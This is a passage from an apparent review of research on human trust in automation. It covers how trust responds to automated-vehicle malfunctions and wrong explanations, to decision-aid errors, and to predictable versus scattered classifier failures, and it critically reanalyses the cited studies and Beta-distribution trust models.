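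Mean trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.75 before use, 5.32 after the reliable clips and 4.04 after the clips with malfunctions. The rise and the fall were both significant (p < .001), and final trust was significantly lower than initial trust (p = .004). Participants also felt less safe, and their mean safety rating fell from 5.69 to 4.22. Trust ratings varied more after the malfunctions (the standard deviation rose from 0.99 to 1.39), so the same six failures seem to have reduced some people's trust much more than others'.

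The fall of 1.28 points is about twice as large as the fall after the malfunction in the first Ulm experiment, which used a version of the same trust questionnaire. More failures may lower trust further. Hensch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a single faulty signal lowered pedestrians' trust only temporarily, but their participants gave their last rating straight after the faulty block, with no reliable period in which trust could recover. Everyone also saw the reliable clips first, and no comparison group continued to see correct signals. Boredom could therefore have contributed, though it is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

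The trust questions were about the light signal, so this result is about specific trust. Hensch and colleagues measured propensity to trust automation only once, at the start, so we don't know whether it also fell.

### Wrong explanations and trust in automated vehicles

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, measured a broader kind of trust before and after people encountered errors. Their 232 participants in the United States watched online clips of a simulated automated car dealing with hazards such as a flat tyre or a pedestrian in the road. A voice and dashboard text explained what the car was doing and why.

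Each participant saw nine scenes, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian, and the accurate explanation was that it was braking because of a pedestrian. Another version gave the correct action but the wrong reason, that the car was braking because of a cyclist. The worst version got both wrong, explaining that the car was merging right because of a cyclist. The researchers dropped three scenes from the analysis because the car drove imperfectly in them.

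| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

All the differences between versions were highly significant (p < .001). Participants also chose between relying on the car and taking control, and the share choosing the car fell from about 37% to 24% and then 16%. Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell when the driving had not changed. But if a car's software misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist in an explanation, a passenger has some reason to worry that the same software will make similar errors when it steers.

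Before and after the clips, participants also answered four questions about automated vehicles in general, on how adaptable and safe they are, how much participants trusted them and whether they would recommend a ride to a friend. Kaufman and colleagues compared each person's answers with a paired t-test and found no significant change. The only significant before-and-after change was that people felt they understood less well why an automated vehicle makes its decisions (p < .001). The paper does not give the averages, so the size of any change is unknown. However, a paired test with 232 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.18 standard deviations, so a large undetected fall is unlikely.

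Kaufman and colleagues describe their before-and-after measure as trust "as a disposition", but it asked about automated vehicles, which are one class of systems, and not about automation as a whole. This labelling is common. Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles*, asked survey respondents "In general, how much would you trust an autonomous vehicle" and treated the answers as a mixture of dispositional and initial learned trust. The result from the clips is therefore evidence that trust in a class of systems held steady after one car made mistakes. General trust probably held too, since it would be odd for one car's mistakes to change someone's view of all machines but not of similar cars, but no one measured it.

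Another explanation for why trust in self-driving cars in general held is that the simulated ride carried too little risk, since participants sat at home and no error could hurt them. Kaufman and colleagues accept that such answers may not match what people would feel or do on a real road. Low risk cannot be the whole explanation, because ratings of the particular car fell steeply under the same conditions. It would have to affect the two kinds of trust differently. This is possible, because a person can rate a car lower after watching a clip without feeling threatened, but may need a real fright before reconsidering self-driving cars altogether.

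I think the kind of error matters more than either of these explanations allows. Two thirds of the clips contained a wrong explanation, so participants met plenty of errors, which people often don't in short trials of decision aids. But they saw little bad driving. On average, only one of a participant's nine scenes was among the three that the researchers later dropped for faults such as speeding or crossing the centre line. In the other scenes, the car repeatedly drove safely and adapted to conditions, including near-collisions and skidding on a wet road. Two of the four general questions were about safety and adaptability, so any trust participants gained from the driving could have cancelled what they lost from the explanations. A comparison group that heard only accurate explanations would have shown whether this happened.

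Participants also saw each scene three times with different explanations, and many must have guessed that the researchers had planted the wrong ones. If so, they had little reason to blame automated vehicles in general. The steady score is therefore compatible with stable trust in automated vehicles generally, but we would also expect it from people who faced little uncertainty about the driving and saw the wrong explanations as part of an experiment.

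The influence of general trust on trust in a particular car was easier to see. People who began with more trust in automated vehicles reported more comfort relying on the car in the clips (r = .52) and more confidence in its driving (r = .51).

### How the situation changes trust

Some of the variation in the ratings came from the scenes. Participants rated how much risk of harm each scene would carry in the real world. For each additional point of average rated harm, comfort with relying on the car was 0.43 points lower, regardless of the explanation. When the driving was more difficult, people were more willing to leave the car in charge, perhaps because they doubted that they could do better themselves. This is a fairly clear example of what Hoff and Bashir call situational trust, because the circumstances changed while the quality of the driving stayed the same.

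Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, varied both risk information and errors. They randomly assigned 70 participants to three groups. One group was told that self-driving vehicles have 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. Another was told that human error causes 94% of serious crashes and that self-driving vehicles could eliminate this error. The third received no risk information. Everyone then watched videos of two real rides, in varying order. The car drove smoothly in one ride. In the other, it could not get through a construction zone, received wrong guidance from remote staff, and gave the passenger no clear explanation of the problem.

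The information accounted for about 43% of the variation in initial learned trust, which was lowest in the group that had heard about accident rates. After the rides, the information had almost no effect.

| Trust after the ride, 1 to 7 | Ride with errors | Ride without errors |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk information | 3.22 | 5.12 |
| No risk information | 3.39 | 5.18 |
| Low-risk information | 3.49 | 5.35 |

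Errors made a difference of about 1.8 points (p < .001), while the effect of risk information was not significant (p = .745). The analysis controlled for initial learned trust, which the information had already changed, so it could have hidden any effect that worked through that trust. But the averages for the high-risk and low-risk groups differed by only about a quarter of a point.

Avetisyan and colleagues used a questionnaire designed to measure situational trust, and the ratings shifted within minutes as the same person went from one ride to the other. The ratings mostly followed the car's performance, which belongs to dynamic learned trust in Hoff and Bashir's model. But the construction zone, where the car could make mistakes, was also a harder situation, and perceived risk was higher on that ride (about 5.2, against 3.8 on the smooth one). Situational and learned trust therefore changed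 together, and the experiment cannot separate them.

It also suggests that a warning does not always protect trust. People who had heard that self-driving vehicles crash more often still rated the faulty ride 1.90 points lower than the smooth one, almost the same gap as in the group that had heard nothing (1.79). At Ulm, the briefing seemed to protect trust. Passengers who hear an accident rate learn that something may go wrong, whereas those briefed at Ulm learned what would go wrong and how the car would respond. The experiments differ in many other ways, but their results may mean that a warning helps when it makes the car's behaviour easier to predict.

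### People who have ridden in driverless taxis

People who have used driverless taxis have faced real rather than simulated risk, and surveys find large differences between them and people who have not. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 7% had ridden in a self-driving car. Of these, 72% would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of people who had never ridden in one. Riders were also about three times as likely to trust that AI-powered transport is more reliable. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders would be extremely or very comfortable. Comfort is not the same as trust, but a person who distrusted the car would seldom feel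 comfortable in it.

These gaps do not show how much riding changes people's trust, because riders choose to ride. Someone who already trusts self-driving cars is more likely to book one, so this self-selection would make riders more trusting than non-riders even if the ride had no effect. Applied to 1,000 adults, Batur and Pendyala's percentages give 70 riders, 50 of them comfortable, and 930 non-riders, 195 of them comfortable. So 50 of the 245 comfortable people have ridden (20%), compared with 20 of the 755 others (under 3%). Self-selection alone would produce the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders if comfortable people were about eight times as likely as others to take a ride.

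An eightfold difference is large but plausible. Batur and Pendyala found that adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden in an automated car as those aged 65 or over, and that people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college or an associate degree. Younger and more educated people were also more comfortable with the cars. According to ITS Digest, a trade publication, 51% of robotaxi riders in a 2023 survey by the market research company J.D. Power kept an already high level of trust during the ride, and 47% gained trust. The first figure suggests that people who already trusted the cars were more likely to ride, and the second suggests that riding increased trust, at least as riders remember it.

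In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), 31 drivers rated their trust before and after first driving an automated car in real traffic, and the average rose from 4.84 to 6.12 (p < .001). Because the same people gave both ratings, the rise doesn't reflect differences between people who have tried such a car and people who haven't. Experience on real roads can evidently raise trust quickly, though people who agree to such a study may be unusually open to the technology.

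The surveys compare riders with non-riders and do not separate good rides from bad ones, so they cannot show how errors on a real road affect trust. Most riders have probably tried only one or two companies' cars, but the surveys asked about self-driving cars in general. If even part of the gap between riders and non-riders comes from the rides themselves, then experience with a particular car can change trust in the whole class. In that case, the scores in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment may have stayed steady more because participants were only watching clips than because people hold such attitudes firmly.

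## Decision aids seen for a short time: why few errors hide how trust responds

In most of the driving experiments, the researchers made sure that participants saw the car or its signals fail. Decision aids are programs that advise a person who makes the final decision. Experiments on them often last only a few minutes, so a fairly reliable aid may make hardly any errors. Errors can lower trust measurably only if they occur, users notice them, and they have bad consequences for users. When one of these conditions is missing, people whose trust is robust and people whose trust would collapse at the first clear failure can give the same ratings.

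### How many errors a user sees

Suppose an aid is 95% reliable and each error is independent of the last. The probability of ten correct answers in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, so about 60% of users see no error in ten trials. Another 32% see exactly one. If everyone who sees an error loses 10 points of trust, the group's average falls by 4 points, and any trust gained from the correct answers will offset some of that. An experimenter needs 59 trials to give each participant a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

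Users face the same problem when they judge the machine. Suppose Ruth's lookout aid has worked on all of its first twenty crossings. The usual upper limit on its error rate is the rate at which twenty successes in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − e)²⁰ = 0.05 gives e = 0.139, so this record is compatible with a perfect aid and also with one that fails on about one crossing in seven. Ruth has a lot of epistemic uncertainty, but she has seen nothing that would make her aware of it. If she reports high trust at this point, we learn how she responds to successes.

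*The Development of Overtrust* shows how the length of an experiment can affect what it finds about trust. In a simulated 28-day jungle trip, participants left a robot to feed their pet. They rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 at the start and after each week. The average rose from 5.0 to 7.2, 7.5 and 7.8 over three weeks without errors. In the fourth week the robot malfunctioned, and trust dropped to 3.4. If the simulation had ended after three weeks, it would have shown trust rising and levelling off, but not that a malfunction could take it below its starting level.

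### Errors that users do not notice

An error cannot lower a user's trust through experience if the user thinks the answer was correct. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied what happens when advice gets worse without users being told. Across four experiments, 131 people sorted geometric forms into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They received advice from a supposed AI that the researchers had made up. The advice was right about 90% of the time for 72 trials. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in three blocks of 24 trials, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

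Participants rated their trust five times, and it fell, but not immediately. The second rating, which followed the block at 75% accuracy, was not reliably different from the first. Only the third, after the blocks at 60% and 45%, was clearly lower. A typical participant had received about 13 wrong pieces of advice in 96 trials by the second rating, and about 36 in 144 by the third. If the experiment had stopped after 96 trials, trust would have seemed unaffected by a drop in accuracy from 90% to 75%.

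According to the paper's abstract, trust instead rose as the advice got worse, and the sign of the published estimate seems to fit this. But the results, discussion and conclusion all describe a fall. In Paderborn University's press release *AI study shows*, Peters also says that participants trusted the AI less once its advice got worse, and that trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved. The abstract is probably wrong, so the study is poor evidence that bad advice can raise trust.

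The delay makes sense given what participants could observe. Peters and Scharlau describe feedback during practice but none during the trials with advice, so people had to judge the AI largely by comparing its answers with their own. Their average score without advice corresponds to about 68% correct answers. If their errors and the AI's were unrelated, they would have agreed with the AI on about 65% of trials when it was 90% accurate (0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.1) and on 59% when it was 75% accurate. That is about one more disagreement per block of 24 trials than at 90% accuracy, which is easy to miss. At 45% accuracy, there would have been about four more.

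Peters and Scharlau also told some participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, but this did not improve their performance. Such a warning makes people more suspicious without making them better at recognising a wrong answer, which may be why it did not help.

Smaller losses of reliability should be even harder to detect. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses reports from 60 people whose aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. It examines how many people had reported a change after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials. The number of trials matters because the extra errors grow faster than the chance variation. An aid that drops from 90% to 85% makes one extra error in 20 trials on average, but the number of errors from a steady 90% aid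 already varies by about 1.3 (one standard deviation). Over 100 trials, the drop adds five errors on average, compared with a standard deviation of 3.

Users may also encounter many errors without noticing them, because some errors are less conspicuous than others. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) varied how much people used a decision aid and how salient its errors were, then examined how closely their estimates of its reliability matched the truth. Such estimates are a useful supplement to trust ratings. When a person's trust stays level, an unchanged estimate means she probably missed the errors, while a lower estimate means she noticed them and trusts the aid anyway, which is much better evidence of robust trust.

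Trust ratings sometimes move in the opposite direction to a system's performance. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust in a robot fell after a block of trials without errors, then rose after the robot had failed (p = .008) and again by the next measurement. Something other than the failures, such as growing familiarity with the task, may have raised the ratings and hidden a loss of trust. Some users do not even notice that a program's outputs are random.

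### What one error does to trust

To see the effect of a single error, researchers need to measure trust before and after it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after each of 40 trials, which gave 39 before-and-after comparisons for each of 75 people. Participants looked at 150 pictures and later had to pick out the ones they had seen. On each trial they chose between two pictures, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and good performance earned a bonus of up to $5.

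| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The table can be used to test whether an error must do harm to lower trust. When participants started with the right answer and wrong advice led them to abandon it, trust fell by 5.0 points. When they kept the right answer despite the advice, so that the error did no harm, trust fell by 3.7 (p = .01 for the difference). Harm alone may not explain the difference, since participants chose when to follow the advice and were probably surer of themselves when they ignored it. Still, errors that people notice seem to lower trust even when they do no harm, though by less than harmful errors do.

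The user's own ability may also matter. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the participant had first answered correctly and by 4.2 points when the participant had also been wrong, though this difference could be chance (p = .07). It would fit a finding cited in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) that people judge an automated system more harshly for failing at easy tasks than at difficult ones. Ruth, for example, would presumably lose more trust in her aid if it missed a tanker at noon than if it missed a kayak at dusk.

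In comparable situations, an error lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. If each success adds 1.2 points and each error removes 3.7, three successes almost cancel one error. With an aid that is 75% reliable, a user could see ten errors in forty trials, lose trust after each one, and finish about where she started. An experiment that measured trust only at the beginning and end would miss these changes.

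General trust had no detectable effect on how much trust changed after each success or failure, but it did predict final trust. When aids were equally reliable, a participant who scored 10 points higher on propensity to trust automation finished with about 4.5 points more trust in the aid (p < .01). In the baggage experiments, by contrast, the influence of general trust had largely disappeared by the end. The forty trials here took most participants about nine minutes, which may have been too short for experience with the aid to outweigh the general trust they started with.

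### A model that counts successes and failures

Researchers have tried to turn such patterns into equations since the early 1990s. John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated orange juice plant for 60 trials, during which a pump failed twice. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, Lee and Moray's model calculates trust after each trial from trust after the previous trial, the plant's performance in both trials, and any faults in either. The model is consistent with trust having some inertia, but applying it elsewhere requires first deciding what counts as performance and as a fault.

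Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simpler model based on the Beta distribution, a probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe a user at any moment. One, a, is the weight of her good experience, and the other, b, is the weight of her bad experience. The model's prediction of her trust is

trust = a / (a + b).

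Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. These amounts can differ from person to person. The starting values of a and b represent trust before use. Their ratio gives the level of trust, and their sum determines how firmly the user holds it, since one more experience changes trust less when the sum is large.

Suppose Ben and Mara, two new skippers, both start at a = 6 and b = 2, so their initial trust is 0.75. For both, a success adds 1 to a. A failure adds 2 to b for Ben and 8 for Mara. After twelve successes, a is 18 and b is still 2, so both have trust of 18/20, or 0.90. When the aid then makes an error, Ben's trust falls to 18/22, or 0.82, and Mara's falls to 18/28, or 0.64.

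Before the error, no rating could have told them apart. With a 95% reliable aid, there is a 54% chance (0.95¹²) that the first twelve trials contain no error, and an experiment that stopped there would describe Ben and Mara as equally trusting. They also have different futures. If each success adds s, each failure adds f and the aid's reliability is r, trust eventually settles at

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

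With r = 0.95, long-run trust is 0.90 for Ben and 0.70 for Mara. The rating after twelve successes happens to match Ben's long-run trust but overstates Mara's by 20 percentage points. The formula does not include the starting values, so in this model a person's initial trust in a machine matters at first but eventually has no effect.

The model also describes trust that really is robust. Suppose a third skipper, Kofi, starts at a = 60 and b = 20. His initial trust is also 0.75, but it takes far more evidence to change it. If successes and failures add the same amounts as for Ben, Kofi's trust is 0.78 after twelve successes and drops only to 0.77 after the first error. So if all three skippers see an error, we can tell from their ratings whose trust is robust.

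Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Drones that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable searched for threats, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had a typical error of about 7 points on a 100-point scale (a root mean square error of 0.072), significantly smaller than those of two earlier models. Following previous research, the model assumes that trust depends on its previous level, that failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and that trust in a given machine stabilises with use.

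### Different patterns of trust change

The model fit some people better than others, and Guo and Yang identified three types of user. Bayesian decision makers adjust their trust roughly as the model predicts. Oscillators' trust swings widely from trial to trial. Disbelievers have very low trust throughout.

Chung and Yang found the same types among 130 people who used a less reliable threat detector, which was right on 62% to 70% of 100 trials. They classed 91 people as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. A disbeliever's steady ratings are weak evidence of robust trust, because trust that starts near the bottom of the scale has almost no room to fall. Disbelievers also acted on their doubts, checking the pictures themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers.

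The Bayesian decision makers illustrate another reason trust might hold steady. Chung and Yang give the average values that the model assigned to each type. For Bayesian decision makers, these values (a = 232 and b = 128 at the start, with 2.2 added to a for each success and 1.9 added to b for each failure) imply that trust starts at 0.64 and is 0.66 after 66 successes and 34 failures. These averages do not describe any actual participant, but they show how someone could see 34 errors without losing trust. That person's trust would hold steady because they expected roughly that many errors from the start, not because they had too little experience or ignored the evidence.

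The model gives a misleading picture of oscillators. The sum of a and b determines both how widely a person's ratings should scatter around the predicted value and how slowly the prediction moves. Oscillators get small starting values, which allow wide scatter, but each failure adds only 0.07 to b, so an error at the start lowers their predicted trust by just half a percentage point. The model treats most of their swings as noise, although some could be strong reactions to particular errors.

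Chung and Yang compared the types on 28 personal characteristics that might predict who will react in which way, and found differences on seven. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and expected less of automated systems. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion, intellect (being imaginative and having wide interests) and "masculinity", a cultural scale about how distinct gender roles should be. Seven differences is encouraging, because chance alone would produce only one or two in 28 tests, but none remains significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The types did not differ significantly in general propensity to trust automation, or in all-or-nothing thinking, which might have been expected to produce wide swings in trust.

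Chung and Yang also built a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the seven characteristics, which predicted people's types with 70% accuracy. Guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker would have been equally accurate, because 91 of the 130 participants were. The tree did identify 88% of disbelievers and all the oscillators, whom that guess would miss. But these figures seem to include people whose data were used to build the tree, since no whole number of correct predictions among the 26 people set aside for testing gives exactly 70.0%. The tree may therefore be less accurate for new users.

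### When a single error is enough

A short experiment can reveal a response to errors if the researchers ensure that an error occurs and that people care about it. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people just 14 images each, every one with an AI's classification. Participants played military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful pictures. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, while the remaining participants saw no error. The error was mild or severe, as judged by a separate group of 117 people, and came first, last or at a random point. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

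Freel and colleagues fixed the number of errors at one, which let them measure its effect. If they had left errors to chance, with a probability of 1 in 14 on each image, about 35% of participants would have seen none. In the military role, a severe error on the last image left trust about 0.85 points lower than no error did (p < .001), and 0.91 points lower than a mild error in the same place. Averaged over both roles, trust was 2.72 after a severe final error and 3.35 after a mild one. One participant wrote that the AI had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one".

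Few errors therefore do not always mean a small response, but the effect depended on the circumstances. Among people playing moderators, no difference between groups was significant, including a fall of 0.55 points after a severe final error compared with no error. No participant in either role faced a real threat, so the military participants were reacting to imagined consequences. Real consequences might have produced a larger response, or led the moderators to respond as the military participants did.

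The evidence about timing is weaker. Freel and colleagues conclude that late severe errors do the most damage, which they attribute to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events extra weight. But they do not report a significant difference between a severe error at the end and one at the beginning, which is the most direct comparison. When they left out the groups that saw no errors, the evidence that the effect of timing depends on severity also weakened (p = .08). Participants gave their ratings straight after the last image, so they saw 13 correct classifications after an early error and none after a late one. Late errors may therefore appear to do lasting damage partly because trust had no time to recover.

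Other research points in the opposite direction. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Rossi and others in which a robot's severe errors damaged trust more when they came at the beginning of the interaction. The Beta model supports neither view because it does not account for the order of events. Thirteen successes and one failure give Ben a final trust of 0.83 wherever the failure comes. If order matters, the model needs an extra rule, such as one that gradually discounts old experience or gives first impressions more weight.

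### When reliability changes over hundreds of trials

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested how much a machine's early performance matters over 300 trials. Participants had to identify the dominant colour in an image and were given an automated recommendation. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Trust declined in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. In a second experiment, where reliability rose from 70% to 100%, trust increased. With two options, an aid that is right half the time is no better than chance, and people who have learned this may stop paying attention to it. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people should start using an automated system only once it is reliable enough.

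Another possible explanation is that participants could not tell that the aid had improved. They received no feedback on their answers. In a follow-up, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), the images were 51% one colour and 49% the other, so an aid's mistake was hard to spot. The 80 people in the analysis again used an aid whose reliability moved between 50% and 100% in steps of 10 points, with 50 trials at each step. Such an aid makes about 75 errors in all, yet average trust did not change significantly in either group, and the groups did not differ.

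Holland and colleagues measured how often participants switched to the aid's answer after first disagreeing with it. Participants switched more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse. These two trends differed significantly (p < .001), though neither was significant by itself. The trust ratings alone would not have shown this change in behaviour. Participants may have picked up some information about the aid's reliability without it affecting their ratings.

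Unnoticed errors do not seem to fully explain the flat ratings. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ran a similar experiment in which 80 people learned the true answer after every trial and their accuracy affected their pay. All three conditions for a response were therefore present, yet trust still did not follow the aid's reliability up or down. But people who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with the one that was right half the time.

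With Ben's values, the Beta model predicts trust of 0.97 after the first 50 trials with the perfect aid and 0.37 after the first 50 with the poor one. As reliability changed, the two groups would converge, both finishing at 0.60 because they had seen the same number of successes and failures. Instead, the gap between the groups remained. Their early experience seems to have fixed their opinion of the aid, and about 250 further trials with feedback did not change it.

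This is the strongest evidence here that a lack of visible errors does not explain every steady rating. However, the published statistics suggest that Holland and Neyedli treated each person's ratings in different blocks as if they came from different people. That would exaggerate the evidence for a gap between the groups, though the gap would probably remain significant even after a severe correction (p of about .03). It would also make changes within each person harder to detect, so the analysis may have missed a small tendency for trust to follow reliability. But a change as large as the model predicts, 37 percentage points down in one group and 23 up in the other, would have been hard to miss.

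## A letter classifier with predictable errors: does knowing where it fails matter?

The experiments on decision aids mostly varied how often a system was wrong. But two systems can have the same error rate and fail in different situations, like Ruth's lookout aids, one of which fails in fog and the other erratically. If predictability itself affects trust, people should respond differently to two such systems, at least once they know the pattern of errors.

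Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Like Lee and See, they hold that trust requires risk, and they treat trust in an AI system as an attempt to anticipate the effects of its behaviour under that risk. On their account, a person trusts a system when she believes it can fulfil a "contract" and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The contract can be any behaviour she counts on, such as classifying correctly or treating two groups of people equally.

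Jacovi and colleagues' main example compares two classifiers that choose between two answers and are each right half the time. One answers at random, while the other is usually right about some kinds of case and usually wrong about others, like a credit-scoring model that works better for some groups of applicants. An explanation that reveals this pattern leaves the accuracy at 50%, but it helps the user know when to believe the model. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends less on its overall accuracy than on whether the user knows what distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones.

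As with the fog-blind aid, a user who knows where the second classifier fails should trust it more in the cases it handles well and less in the cases it handles badly. It is less clear whether she should trust it more overall. Her trust also doesn't prove that she can anticipate the system, since someone may trust a program because its interface looks expensive. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted because it would stay the same if the program got worse.

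### The Sandia experiment

Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, tested these ideas on 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The employees watched what they believed were machine-learning programs identifying letters. On each trial a white S or H appeared, followed by the program's answer in yellow. Participants only had to respond on 16 occasional checks per block, when they reported whether the previous answer had been right. Their average accuracy was between 93% and 97%, so they were noticing the errors.

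Everyone watched four programs for 160 trials each, with 80 trials for each letter.

| Program | Correct on one letter | Correct on the other | Errors on each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% reliable, errors spread evenly | 60% | 60% | 32 and 32 |
| 60% reliable, errors concentrated | 80% | 40% | 16 and 48 |
| 90% reliable, errors spread evenly | 90% | 90% | 8 and 8 |
| 90% reliable, errors concentrated | 95% | 85% | 4 and 12 |

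Before watching a program with concentrated errors, half the participants read a sentence naming the letter it handled better. After each block, everyone rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the program to identify S, H and all letters.

Even the concentrated errors were not very predictable. Suppose a participant saw each white letter and tried to forecast whether the program would get it right. With the evenly spread 60% program, she would do best to expect a right answer every time, and she would be correct on 60% of trials. With the concentrated version, she would do best to expect right answers on the better letter and wrong ones on the worse letter, and she would be correct on 70%. But with either 90% program, she would do best to always expect a right answer, so knowing the pattern would not improve her forecasts. Ruth, by contrast, can foresee every failure of the fog-blind aid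 once she knows about the fog.

### Trust ratings and advance information

Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing whether trust is warranted by changing how well a system works and seeing whether trust changes too. The Sandia ratings pass that test, since participants trusted the programs that were 90% accurate much more than those that were 60% accurate (p < .001 when errors were spread evenly).

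The effect of concentrating the errors on one letter depended on how many errors the program made. Participants rated the 60% program as significantly more trustworthy on the letter it classified better than on the other (p < .0001), but their ratings of the 90% program did not differ significantly between the letters. Stites and colleagues write in their discussion that the ratings did not distinguish the two letters, even among people who knew about the difference in advance. Their results support this only for the 90% program.

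The lack of a difference for the 90% program is easy to understand. It made only 16 errors, 4 on one letter and 12 on the other. If errors fell on the two letters at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so even a participant who kept a perfect tally could not have been sure that the letters differed. For the 60% program, whose errors split 16 and 48, the chance is less than one in a million. Informed participants knew that the 90% program was weaker on one letter, but not by how much. They saw it get 85% of those letters right, so they could reasonably give both letters the same mark out of five.

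Advance information made no significant difference to the ratings of either program with concentrated errors. For the 60% program, this may be because the uninformed participants had seen 64 errors by the end of the block and could tell where most of them fell. If the sentence affected trust during the first ten or twenty trials, ratings taken after 160 would probably not have shown it. The groups were also small. With 12 people in each, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is a very large effect, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

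Stites and colleagues conclude that people develop trust mainly by observing a program, and that their results do not support the prediction they draw from Jacovi and colleagues. But they also cite a meta-analysis of 89 experiments in which giving people more information about a system tended to improve trust and performance, though it may also have led them to rely on the system too much when it was wrong. A better test would inform people about failures they are unlikely to discover themselves. Ruth would learn a lot from a note about fog in July, but little in November, after she had seen the aid fail in fog a dozen times.

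Stites and colleagues also did not test whether people's overall trust differed between two programs of equal accuracy, which is the comparison closest to Jacovi and colleagues' example, because they analysed the ratings of programs with evenly spread errors and programs with concentrated errors separately.

### Brain responses to a program's errors

Stites and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps. They averaged the signal over many trials to see how the brain typically responds to the program's answer. No known brain response is specific to trust, so the researchers looked at how the response to errors changed with reliability, the position of the errors and advance information.

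Two brain responses distinguished errors from correct answers. The earlier one appeared over the front of the head about a fifth of a second after the program's answer. It was larger after errors (p < .001) but did not vary with the program's reliability, and probably reflects people noticing the error. The later one appeared over the back of the head at least half a second after the answer, and resembles the brain's response to rare or surprising events. It was larger after errors than after correct answers for the 90% programs (p < .001), but the difference was not significant for the 60% programs (p = .16). Errors therefore seem to have surprised people more when they were rare.

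Neither response depended on which letter the program got wrong, or on whether the participant knew its weaker letter in advance. But the ratings show that people did learn where the 60% program failed, and the brain data on this point are limited, so these results don't establish that the brain registers how often a program fails but not where. Across both programs with concentrated errors, each participant saw only 20 errors on the better letter, and the researchers discarded about a fifth of all trials because of blinks, movement and other interference.

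The design came from de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*. Their analysis covered 19 people, who watched four algorithms judge which way an arrow pointed. Participants read that top programmers had written two of the algorithms and poor programmers the other two, but each pair contained one algorithm that was 90% reliable and one that was 60% reliable. The descriptions affected trust at first, but after people had watched each algorithm once, their ratings followed its actual reliability. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, the descriptions shaped initial learned trust, and performance soon shaped dynamic learned trust. Stites and colleagues took no ratings before each block, so they could not have observed the effect of descriptions on initial trust.

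De Visser and colleagues found that the earlier brain response to errors was larger for the reliable algorithms (6.3 microvolts) than for the unreliable ones (3.6). It also rose with trust, which they took as evidence that awareness of errors is an important part of trust. But people trusted the reliable algorithms more, and those algorithms made fewer errors. The analysis of trust did not control for reliability, so the rarity of the errors could explain the whole relationship between trust and the brain response.

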